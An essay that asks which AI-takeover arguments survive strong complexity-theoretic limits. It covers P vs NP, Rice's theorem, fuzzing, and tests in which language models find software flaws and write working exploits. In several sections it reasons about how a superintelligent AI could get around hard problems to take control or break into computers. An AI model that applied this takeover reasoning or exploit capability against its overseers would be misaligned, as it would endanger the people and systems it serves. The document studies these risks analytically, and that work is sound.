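# Which AI risk conclusions survive strong complexity-theoretic limits on intelligence

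## What would complexity theory forbid a superintelligence to do?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the problem gets larger. Complexity theorists believe, mostly without proof, that many useful problems have no fast general method of solution on any machine. Critics of AI risk use this belief to object to arguments about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Some of those arguments predict a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, quickly or gradually. Others concern takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and how fast it goes. The critics reason that if designing a better mind or outwitting a civilisation means solving problems that no computer can solve quickly,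 then a superintelligence would get stuck on the same problems people do. The writer Ramez Naam made this argument against the idea that an AI could improve itself into a godlike mind almost overnight, and the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him at length to rebut him.

The theorems and conjectures behind the objection cover less than the phrase "impossible for any computer" suggests, which limits how far the objection applies.

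### Easy, hard and undecidable problems

In complexity theory, a problem is a whole family of questions, such as finding the shortest round trip through any list of cities, and an instance is one member of that family, such as a particular map of 50 cities. An algorithm solves the problem only if it gives the right answer on every instance. Theorists grade algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the instance, written as n. They count growth like n or n² as efficient, but not growth like 2ⁿ. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* compares the gap to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. In the same time, a machine a million times faster would only reach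 n = 120, whereas for an n² algorithm the same speed-up would multiply the feasible size by a thousand.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof, called a witness, that is quick to check, even if it is hard to find. One such problem is whether a map has a round trip through every city that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A 900-kilometre trip is a witness, because anyone can check that it visits every city and add up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether NP contains anything outside P is the P versus NP question, which is unsolved.

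A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, and so is Sudoku on boards of any size. Either both have efficient algorithms or neither does, and most experts think neither does. A problem in P can still take too long to solve in practice. As Aaronson points out, an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at any size people care about. "Tractable" is therefore best kept for problems where the exponent is small and the computation is feasible at the sizes that matter.

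Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program, however fast, can answer correctly on every input. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936, when he proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly all questions about what programs do, which matters for software security. Here too, the limit rules out only a method that never fails, and we can still easily tell that many individual programs stop.

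A limit on size can also make an undecidable problem decidable, though still slow to solve. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. But in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Kurt Gödel observed that a computer can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. It can try every string of that length, though with n at 1,000 the universe would decay long before the search ended. Gödel also asked whether a much faster method exists, which is in substance the P versus NP question, though it didn't get that name until fifteen years later.

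NP-hardness concerns how the running time of general methods grows in the worst case. An NP-hard problem can still have a fast algorithm for one special kind of instance, or a good heuristic, a method that often finds a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. Aaronson grants that even if P ≠ NP, excellent heuristics might exist for most of the instances that arise in practice. He adds that such caveats do not justify dismissing complexity arguments whenever their conclusions are unwelcome.

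### The travelling salesman

The round-trip problem, known as the travelling salesman problem, is the best-documented example of this. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. For n cities, the fastest known method that guarantees the shortest tour on every map takes a number of steps that grows roughly as 2ⁿ, so it becomes useless before n reaches a hundred.

Researchers nevertheless found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in 2005 and 2006, solving a layout problem from chip design at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Their program, Concorde, computes an upper and a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour. The upper bound is the length of a very good tour found by a heuristic. The lower bound comes from a relaxed version of the problem, which lets a tour use fractions of a link and which computers solve quickly. Concorde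 raises the lower bound by adding rules that every real tour obeys but the fractional solution breaks. Where progress stalls, it splits the remaining tours into those that use a certain link and those that do not, and bounds each group separately. When the upper and lower bounds meet, the tour is provably the shortest.

The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists later, larger solutions, with optimal tours through 109,399 and 119,614 stars. The larger figure slightly overstates the achievement, because 10,215 of those stars lie on an outer rim and the instance splits into two problems. The 109,399-star tour took ten days on a network of processors.

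The processor time needed has also fallen. Waterloo's researchers and their colleagues used about 250 years of it to find the shortest route through 49,687 British pubs, finishing in 2018. In 2025, 81,998 South Korean bars took about 44 years, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, though the team wonders whether its new methods were lucky on that map. Most of the effort went into proving that the tour was the shortest, which isn't necessary for using it. The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had a tour within 0.09% of the shortest an hour after receiving the data, and one of the shortest possible length by the next day. Proving that no shorter tour existed took about two more months.

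Nobody has an exact solution to the traveling salesman problem for 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Yuichi Nagata set the current record, a tour within 0.0471%, on 17 October 2025, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. A tour of 2,079,471 stars is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest possible, and a tour of 1.33 billion stars is at most 0.38% longer.

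Still, even small maps can be very hard to solve. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) describes a family of maps on which Concorde does very badly, and estimates that one with 250 points would take it 216 days. By comparison, Concorde took at most 129 seconds on any map with up to 1,000 points in the standard test collection. Maps that weren't designed to be hard can also cause trouble. The University of Waterloo's *XIA16928* log lists a 16,928-point chip-design instance from 2002 as open. The best known tour has length 52,850 and the lower bound is 52,838, so that tour is at most about 0.02% longer than the shortest possible one.

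### What strong limits assume

Suppose the critics are right about all the unsettled mathematics, so that the standard hardness conjectures are all true and limit every machine, including quantum computers. This assumption, which we call strong limits, has four parts.

**If P ≠ NP**, no NP-hard problem has an efficient general solution, and even some approximations are out of reach. The clearest example is MAX-3SAT. It takes a logical formula made of clauses such as "x, or not y, or z", each joining three different true-or-false variables, and asks for values that make as many clauses true as possible. Choosing each value by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false, which happens one time in eight. A simple procedure without randomness can guarantee the same fraction. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, then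 for every ε > 0, no efficient algorithm satisfies a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses on every such formula, even among formulas whose clauses can all be true at once. A superintelligence limited to efficient algorithms could not guarantee more either.

NP-hard problems differ greatly in how close an efficient algorithm can get to the best answer, so knowing that a task is NP-hard is not enough to determine that limit. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, efficient algorithms can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. But if the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the shortest, unless P = NP.

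Even if P ≠ NP, there could be an algorithm that solves 3SAT with n variables in 2 to the power √n steps. For 1,000 variables, that is about three billion steps, which a computer could do in a few seconds. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which rules out such an algorithm. Under this hypothesis, the time needed for the worst 3SAT formulas with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some constant c greater than 1. Nobody knows what c would be. If c were 1.01, cⁿ would be only about 21,000 for 1,000 variables, so we can't use even this hypothesis to predict how long formulas of a particular size would take.

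**No efficient quantum algorithm for NP-hard problems.** A quantum computer can hold all candidate answers in superposition, but a measurement returns only one of them. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* explains that a quantum computer needs about 2^(n/2) steps to search 2ⁿ candidates if it doesn't exploit the problem's structure. Compared with classical search, this roughly doubles the size of instance that can be solved, but the number of steps still grows exponentially. A quantum algorithm that exploited the structure might do better, and no theorem rules one out.

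Aaronson's conjecture covers all physical methods, not just quantum computers: "There is no physical means to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time." (NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that belong to NP.) He tested one possible counterexample, the folklore claim that soap film stretched between pegs settles into the shortest network connecting them. Finding that network is NP-hard. Aaronson bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap and tried it with three to seven pegs. With three or four, the film usually settled into the shortest network. With more, it often didn't, and sometimes it failed to connect all the pegs.

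**Hardness on average.** Everything up to this point would be compatible with a world in which hard instances exist but almost nobody ever meets one. Impagliazzo named that world Heuristica in 1995, as one of five that the evidence leaves possible:

- In Algorithmica, P = NP or something practically as good holds.
- In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case and easy on average.
- In Pessiland, hard instances are easy to produce, but nobody can produce them together with their solutions, so they are no use for keeping secrets.
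- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist: operations that are easy to carry out and hard to reverse on typical inputs.
- In Cryptomania, strangers can also exchange secrets over an open line, which is what public-key encryption is for.

Most theorists think we live in Cryptomania, a world where public-key cryptography is possible, and strong limits assume they are right. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar example of a one-way function, but an efficient quantum algorithm can recover the factors, so strong limits rely on other functions that no known quantum algorithm can efficiently reverse. A problem is hard on average only for a particular way of generating instances. The existence of codes that resist attack on almost every key therefore doesn't imply that a typical delivery route is hard to plan.

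Nobody has proved any of these conjectures. Each of the other three implies P ≠ NP, so a proof that P = NP would refute all four, and theorists have shown that several broad classes of proof techniques can neither prove nor disprove P = NP. Assuming strong limits therefore concedes a lot to the critics. But the limits would apply to people as well as machines. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and good reasons to think that they cannot.

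### The claim that no theorem supplies

The objection to AI risk often needs more than this. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the objection as an argument that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent would therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, earn slightly more by doing so, and change the world only slightly. This conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that no heuristic could do much better than today's best on the instances that matter.

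No theorem comes close to showing that computational hardness would stop an ambitious AI. A proof would have to describe mathematically the instances that matter, such as the programs that banks and power stations actually run, and then show that no method does well on them. Theorists cannot yet prove even P ≠ NP, which only requires that every efficient method fail on some instances. Strong limits guarantee that hard instances exist and that people can make them, but how often an ambitious AI would have to solve one is an empirical question. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's view that robots bent on defeating humanity would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems, only to have better rough methods than the ones evolution gave people.

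For some tasks the further claim is probably true. Encryption is the obvious candidate, since its designers choose instances that are hard to solve. The claim is also true of the world tour, because today's heuristics have already found a tour that is close to the shortest possible. The record tour shrank by about 0.02% between 2003 and 2025, and no mind can shorten it by as much as another 0.05%.

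Heuristics have made large gains in chess and go, even though both games, on boards of arbitrary size, are at least as hard as any problem in NP. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, go programs still struggled against strong amateurs. Within twenty years go programs played much better, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the complexity of go that no heuristic could improve much on the programs of 1997.

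## When does a hard problem weaken an argument about AI risk?

### The objection

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gives computational complexity as one of six reasons to doubt a technological singularity. In a singularity, a machine would redesign itself and its intelligence would grow exponentially until it far exceeded ours. Computers have gained power exponentially for decades, but the difficulty of some problems grows even faster as the problems get larger. Finding the shortest tour of 21 cities by checking every possible tour takes 20 times as long as it does for 20 cities, and it takes more than four doublings of computing power to offset the difference. Going from 100 cities to 101 takes nearly seven doublings. More computing power also can't make an undecidable problem decidable.

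Walsh acknowledges that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI relies on heuristics. He answers that heuristics have limits too, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately". Håstad's theorem on MAX-3SAT is an example. But Walsh is arguing against runaway growth. In 2016 he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and he thought even quite limited AI was likely to have a large impact on war.

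Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, challenges the case for AI risk itself. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because the word has no technical definition, so claims about what a superintelligence could do rest on intuitions about what "smart" means. Hardness has a definition that doesn't depend on the details of the machine and covers every possible method of solving a problem, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Adams adds that hard problems arise naturally often enough that they will probably limit an AI, just as they limit people. He would also like engineers to use such problems to build barriers around AI. He thinks that anyone who wants extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry, should first produce an argument as rigorous as complexity theory.

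Adams is right that many arguments about superintelligence start by assuming it has godlike computing powers and discuss only how it would then act on the physical world. But his own argument stops being rigorous when it moves from defining hardness to claiming that natural problems will constrain an AI. Hardness is a property of precisely stated problems, and nobody has stated "take over the world" as one, so his claim is as informal as those he criticises. Two of his examples are also NP-hard problems with good approximate solutions. Heuristics already find very good solutions to the shortest round trip problem on enormous maps. For packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit, efficient algorithms can guarantee a value within any chosen percentage of the best.

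### When both sides face the same barrier

Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers, so it doesn't determine which would win a contest between them. To win, he says, robots would need only better rough methods than ours. In the passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

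A winning position in go may have no short witness, unlike a short tour, which is its own witness. To prove that Black can win from a given position, you have to give Black a good answer to every move White might make, and then to every move after that. On boards of arbitrary size, deciding who wins is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length, however long the computation takes. Those problems include everything in NP and probably much more.

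Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the ordinary 19 × 19 board, but solving go exactly looks hopeless there too. An anonymous commenter on the essay, lazygraduatestudent, reports studying complexity theory. They would not be very surprised if, by the heat death of the universe, a quantum computer made from the entire galaxy had failed to work out who wins from a random starting position, and by how much.

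Neither people nor programs can play Go perfectly, so a program only has to play better than its opponent to win. Go programs became far stronger than the best human players. By 2018, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a human working with a program no longer played better than the program alone.

A shared barrier doesn't by itself favour the AI, though. When lazygraduatestudent remarked that if a task is hard, humans can't do it either, Gwern Branwen, who wrote the essay, objected that a critic could just as well conclude that everyone is equally powerful. How much an AI can outperform people depends on how far they are from the best possible performance. That distance was large in go, but nobody can improve on the best checkers programs any more, because researchers solved the game in 2007. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) uses checkers as an example of such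 a limit.

Yampolskiy nevertheless rejects Walsh's argument from complexity. He writes that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also hopes that quantum computers or more exotic machines might avoid the limits, but strong limits rule that out for NP-hard problems.

### Branwen's five premises

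The reconstruction of the objection in Branwen's essay, outlined earlier, has five main premises:

1. Most tasks are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent solves only slightly larger instances.
4. Larger instances bring only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards change little in the long term.

If all five premises are true, no single AI will change much. The critic adds that many AIs together won't change much either. Branwen accepts the logic but thinks each premise is questionable or false.

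**Premises 1 and 2.** Branwen lists seven ways round a hard problem. Strong limits rule out one of them, that the hardness conjectures are false, and leave little hope for another, using randomised algorithms. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson is about as confident that ordinary algorithms can efficiently decide whatever randomised ones can as he is that P ≠ NP. The other five ways don't depend on unsettled mathematics. An agent can rely on typical instances being easier than the worst ones, specialise in one kind of input, accept an approximate answer, change the problem, or work on problems that people never attempt.

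Computers often solve very large problems in these ways. Branwen cites a 2012 program that translates planning problems into logical formulas. It found a plan for one satellite problem by satisfying a formula with 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Changing the problem can be as simple as putting barcodes on a warehouse floor, so that a robot with poor vision always knows where it is.

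Branwen's reply to premise 3 is weaker. He points out that better code, specialised hardware and more computers let one agent handle larger instances than another, and that doubling the size would not be a slight advantage. But if a method takes 2ⁿ steps, going from n = 100 to n = 200 takes about 10³⁰ times as much computing, which is more than any plausible lead in resources could provide. For problems with no structure that an algorithm can exploit, premise 3 is roughly right.

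**Premise 4** is less plausible when agents compete, because small advantages can then bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Branwen also mentions shipping companies, whose profit margins are only a few percent of revenue. If a company earns $100 million and spends $97 million, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by almost a third. Without competition, a route that is 1% shorter saves a traveller only 1% of the distance. Takeover arguments mostly concern contests, so Branwen's reply applies to them.

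**Premise 5.** Advantages also accumulate. Branwen compares the peak rating of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, which was probably the top chess program in 2016. Chess players use the Elo rating system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Here d is 476, so 10^(−476/400) is about 0.065 and the expected score is about 0.94. Suppose that Komodo wins each game with probability p = 0.939 and loses with probability q = 0.061, and that the match goes to the first player to win three games. Komodo can win the match 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2, so its chance of winning is

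p³ + 3p³q + 6p³q² ≈ 0.998.

It would lose about one game in 16, but only about one match in 500.

The expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it isn't quite a probability of winning. Allowing for draws makes the match even more one-sided. A program that won 88% of its games and drew the rest would also score 0.94 per game, but it would win every five-game match except those in which all five games were drawn, about one in 40,000. The rating gap is approximate, since people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents.

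Similarly, one blunder can ruin a long plan. With a 1% chance of a blunder at each step, an agent completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1%, the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

The critic's last step, from one AI to many, fails for a different reason. Branwen argues that software that is no better than a person at any hard problem could still transform society if people ran millions or billions of copies.

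### One plan and every plan

Max H, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, goes further in *10 quick takes about AGI* and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for what AI can do. He argues that its theorems are mainly about general methods, so an agent may still solve a particular instance by exploiting some regularity in it, or avoid the problem altogether.

This is correct about the theorems, but it doesn't follow that single instances are easy. For any one instance, a trivial program can print the answer, but someone has to find that answer first. Strong limits include hardness on average, so for suitable problems, nearly every randomly generated instance is infeasible to solve. Max H expects that even a superintelligence will fail to break some cryptographic algorithms, but he doubts that such failures would do much to protect us.

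He also disputes the claim that if one step of a plan is incomputable, the whole plan is too. The claim is fair for a fixed plan, since one impossible step makes the plan fail, provided that the step needs an exact, general solution. But an AI with several possible plans needs only one of them to work, so a critic would have to find an impossible step in every plan to show that hardness protects us.

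Suppose an AI has 20 plans, and each has a 90% chance of containing an impossible step. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 12% chance that all 20 plans contain one. But if the 90% comes from a single step that every plan needs, there is a 90% chance that all of them are impossible. So a critic of the risk argument has the strongest case when the hard problem is a step that no plan can avoid.

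Finding the best plan may well be a hard problem, but the AI only needs one that is good enough. Max H points out that people design engines and computer processors, even though trying designs at random would lead to a combinatorial explosion. Before anyone had built a modern processor, people could reasonably have guessed that designing one would take an intractable amount of trial and error.

One commenter on his post objects that approximations introduce errors that accumulate over the course of a plan. This problem is serious if the AI has to settle the whole plan in advance, but less so if it can observe the results and adjust.

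### What the objection gets right

Even Branwen concludes from complexity theory that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, but lazygraduatestudent thinks he still dismisses too much. Many problems that come up naturally are hard in practice, and there are theoretical reasons for them to be hard. Airlines, for example, put great effort into scheduling flights with heuristics that probably don't find the best schedule.

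lazygraduatestudent argues that some natural problems may be much harder than breaking a code, contrary to the common answer that natural problems are easier because people design codes to be hard. A code has to be easy to read with the key and hard to read without it, and problems like this are difficult to construct. Natural problems don't have to meet this requirement.

Branwen replied that an AI may be able to control an unstable process that it cannot predict. He added that if AIs cannot control such a process, people will struggle to use it for protection. lazygraduatestudent answered that control doesn't help with a problem like go, which is intractable but not unstable. Both agree that a superintelligence could outperform people at hard problems without solving them perfectly.

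An argument about AI risk cannot assume that a superintelligence would succeed at every task. lazygraduatestudent suggests that accurately predicting how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre might be impossible. Some of that difficulty may come from chaos rather than NP-hardness. In chaotic systems, tiny errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until they ruin the forecast, even if P = NP.

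### A test with four conditions

A hard problem blocks a danger only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Every route to the harm passes through the problem.
2. An approximate answer will not do.
3. The instance is large and unfavourable.
4. The AI cannot choose an easier instance.

How good an approximation has to be depends on the harm. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes a hypothetical dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 but the best approximation only 50. Half may be plenty for an attacker who wants to steal money, but it would be useless to one who needs to disable every missile in an arsenal.

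Size matters because exponential growth is manageable when the input is small. In an example from the same work, a salad bar with five ingredients allows only 32 combinations. Sometimes even a large input is manageable if one feature of it is small. Finding the fewest junctions that together touch every road in a network is NP-hard in general, but a simple algorithm can determine whether ten junctions are enough in about a thousand steps per road, even for a huge network.

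Large instances can also be easy. In his answers to the poll, Aaronson says that real-life instances often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easy, and that people often abandon a line of thought before it leads to a hard instance. But he warns that insisting on the optimal solution often leads to the hard instances.

A problem that is hard in general is less of an obstacle to someone who can choose which instances to solve. Proving theorems is intractable in general, but Aaronson observes that mathematicians mostly work on questions that arise within some explanatory framework, and these tend to be questions they can answer. An AI with many possible targets could likewise skip the hard ones. An AI that needed one particular document couldn't switch targets, but it might find an unlocked copy elsewhere, and then the condition about routes would fail.

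Even if a hard problem fails this test, the danger may not be real, since a plan with no intractable steps can still fail for lack of materials, time or luck. The problem may also delay a harm without preventing it, because the AI has to use worse answers or spend longer looking for an easy case.

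## Does breaking into software require solving undecidable problems?

Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it contains a given kind of security flaw. But an attacker may need just one flaw in one program, so the theorem gives little support to a critic of AI risk who uses it to argue that even a superintelligence would have trouble breaking into computers.

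### Why no program can find every flaw

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes the user's files, but not questions about its text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

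The theorem rests on Turing's result about halting, which has a short proof. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if the program would stop and stopping if it would run for ever. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it runs for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

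No checker can always determine whether a program ever deletes the user's files, because such a checker could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that simulates P on x without letting P touch any files, and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes files if and only if P stops on x, so checking it would determine whether P stops on x. The same construction works for leaking a password or giving a stranger control of the machine.

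Real checkers get around the theorem by accepting some errors. Some flag every program that might be dangerous, including many safe ones, while others miss some flaws but raise fewer false alarms. Programmers can also use formal verification to prove that a particular program lacks a certain kind of flaw.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them. If a machine has no outside input, we can run it until it either halts or returns to an earlier state, which means it will repeat forever. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory already has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so nobody could use this method. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) also argues that a program connected to a network can read and write an unlimited total amount of data, so the unlimited memory assumed in the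 theory is a fair model of it.

A more practical question is whether any input of at most n bits makes a program crash within a set number of steps. This is decidable but NP-hard. A programmer can turn any 3SAT formula into a program that reads values for the formula's variables and crashes exactly when those values make the formula true, so finding a crash means solving 3SAT. Under strong limits, no attacker has an efficient method that finds a flaw in every flawed program.

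### One input against all inputs

A single input that triggers a flaw proves that a program has it, and anyone can check this by running the program. Proving that the program has no such flaw requires accounting for every possible input, and in general no short proof exists. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

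The same asymmetry holds for undecidable questions. An attacker can look for a crash by running the program for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. This search will eventually find a crash if any input causes one, but otherwise it runs forever without confirming that the program is safe. Undecidability is therefore mainly an obstacle for the defender. The search can still take longer than the age of the universe, so the asymmetry doesn't by itself make attacks practical.

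Attacks become practical partly because attackers can often switch to an easier target, as the previous section explained, and partly because a computer can often check a witness automatically. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes sanitizers, tools that insert checks into a program to expose such errors as it runs. With a sanitizer, an attacker can try thousands of guesses and ignore the wrong ones.

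Other flaws are harder to check because whether something counts as a flaw can depend on what the owner wants. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses. A public server is supposed to answer queries from anyone in the world, but if a company's internal server does this, it is a vulnerability.

### The exponential cost of fuzzing

Fuzzing looks for flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google has fuzzed its own and other software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that by 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

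Böhme and Falk measured how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. One set of 25 programs contained known vulnerabilities, so they could count how many the fuzzer rediscovered. They simulated adding machines by compressing the recorded times, as if two machines produced inputs exactly twice as fast as one. This is optimistic, since real machines lose some time to coordination.

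They found that doubling the machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding more flaws in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional flaw multiplies the number needed by a constant factor. A straight line relating the number of extra vulnerabilities to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation.

Their explanation starts from the probability pᵢ that a random input triggers flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is the sum over all flaws of

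1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

A fuzzer is likely to find flaw i once n reaches about 1/pᵢ. Suppose one input in a thousand triggers the most common flaw, one in two thousand triggers the next, one in four thousand the one after that, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then exposes roughly one more flaw, so finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many inputs. This pattern would not hold if all flaws were equally rare, because a fuzzer that tried enough inputs to find one would soon find the rest.

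This result favours a defender who searches first. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month.

Critics such as Walsh have this kind of exponential growth in the computation required in mind when they say that more computing power will not help much. But Böhme and Falk measured particular fuzzers, and their result depends on how rarely the inputs each fuzzer tries trigger a given flaw. A fuzzer with a better way of choosing inputs can trigger the same flaw much more often.

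### Do language models escape the curve?

Suppose a program crashes only when a file begins with one particular sequence of eight bytes. Random testing would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or 18 billion billion, to hit that sequence, but someone who reads the code can write the sequence down at once.

Some fuzzers already use information about the program. Grey-box fuzzers, including both that Böhme and Falk tested, keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and modify them further. White-box fuzzers analyse the program and use constraint solvers to find inputs that reach a given part of it. Constraint solving is NP-hard in general, but the solvers are useful because many of the instances from real programs are easy.

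On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and described its tests in Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated machine and told it, in a single paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, form a hypothesis about a flaw, run the program to test the hypothesis, and repeat. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each run a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final run of the model filtered out trivial reports.

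About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any affected machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The line fails only in a situation that real recordings never produce. Careful reading can find this sort of flaw more easily than random search can. Carlini and colleagues think this one would be difficult to use in an attack.

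In a larger test, the company ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crashes on a five-level severity scale. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest two levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two levels, and on ten fully patched targets it reached the highest level, which means complete control over what the program does next.

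The gap was wider for exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. These exploits worked against that part of Firefox running by itself, which is easier than breaking into the whole browser.

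With the same number of attempts, better models therefore find flaws that earlier methods would have needed vastly more computing to reach. But these comparisons use only one budget per model, so they don't show whether each additional flaw still takes exponentially more computing to find once a model has found the easy ones.

Anthropic sells access to its models, so independent checks of its results matter. Automatic checking helps with memory errors. For example, all 112 Firefox flaws that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla were real. For Mythos Preview, experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. At the time of publication, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret and outsiders could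 not examine them.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two harder tests of exploit writing that university researchers have since built. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in the component of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component's process in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. With two hours per task and the optional security protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both tests, though ExploitBench's creators verified the results.

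### False and trivial reports

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion devices. Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes a report that someone with access to Mythos Preview produced for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty bugs without security implications, most of them real.

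Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, and he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. But several of those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching code after others had removed the easiest flaws. He also thinks that AI tools are much better at finding flaws than traditional tools.

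Other reports to curl show a similar pattern. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By 12 June, the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* (June 2026). Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) estimates that 15–16% of all security reports to the project are real vulnerabilities. That rate is at least as high as before AI tools became common, and many of the remaining reports identify ordinary bugs.

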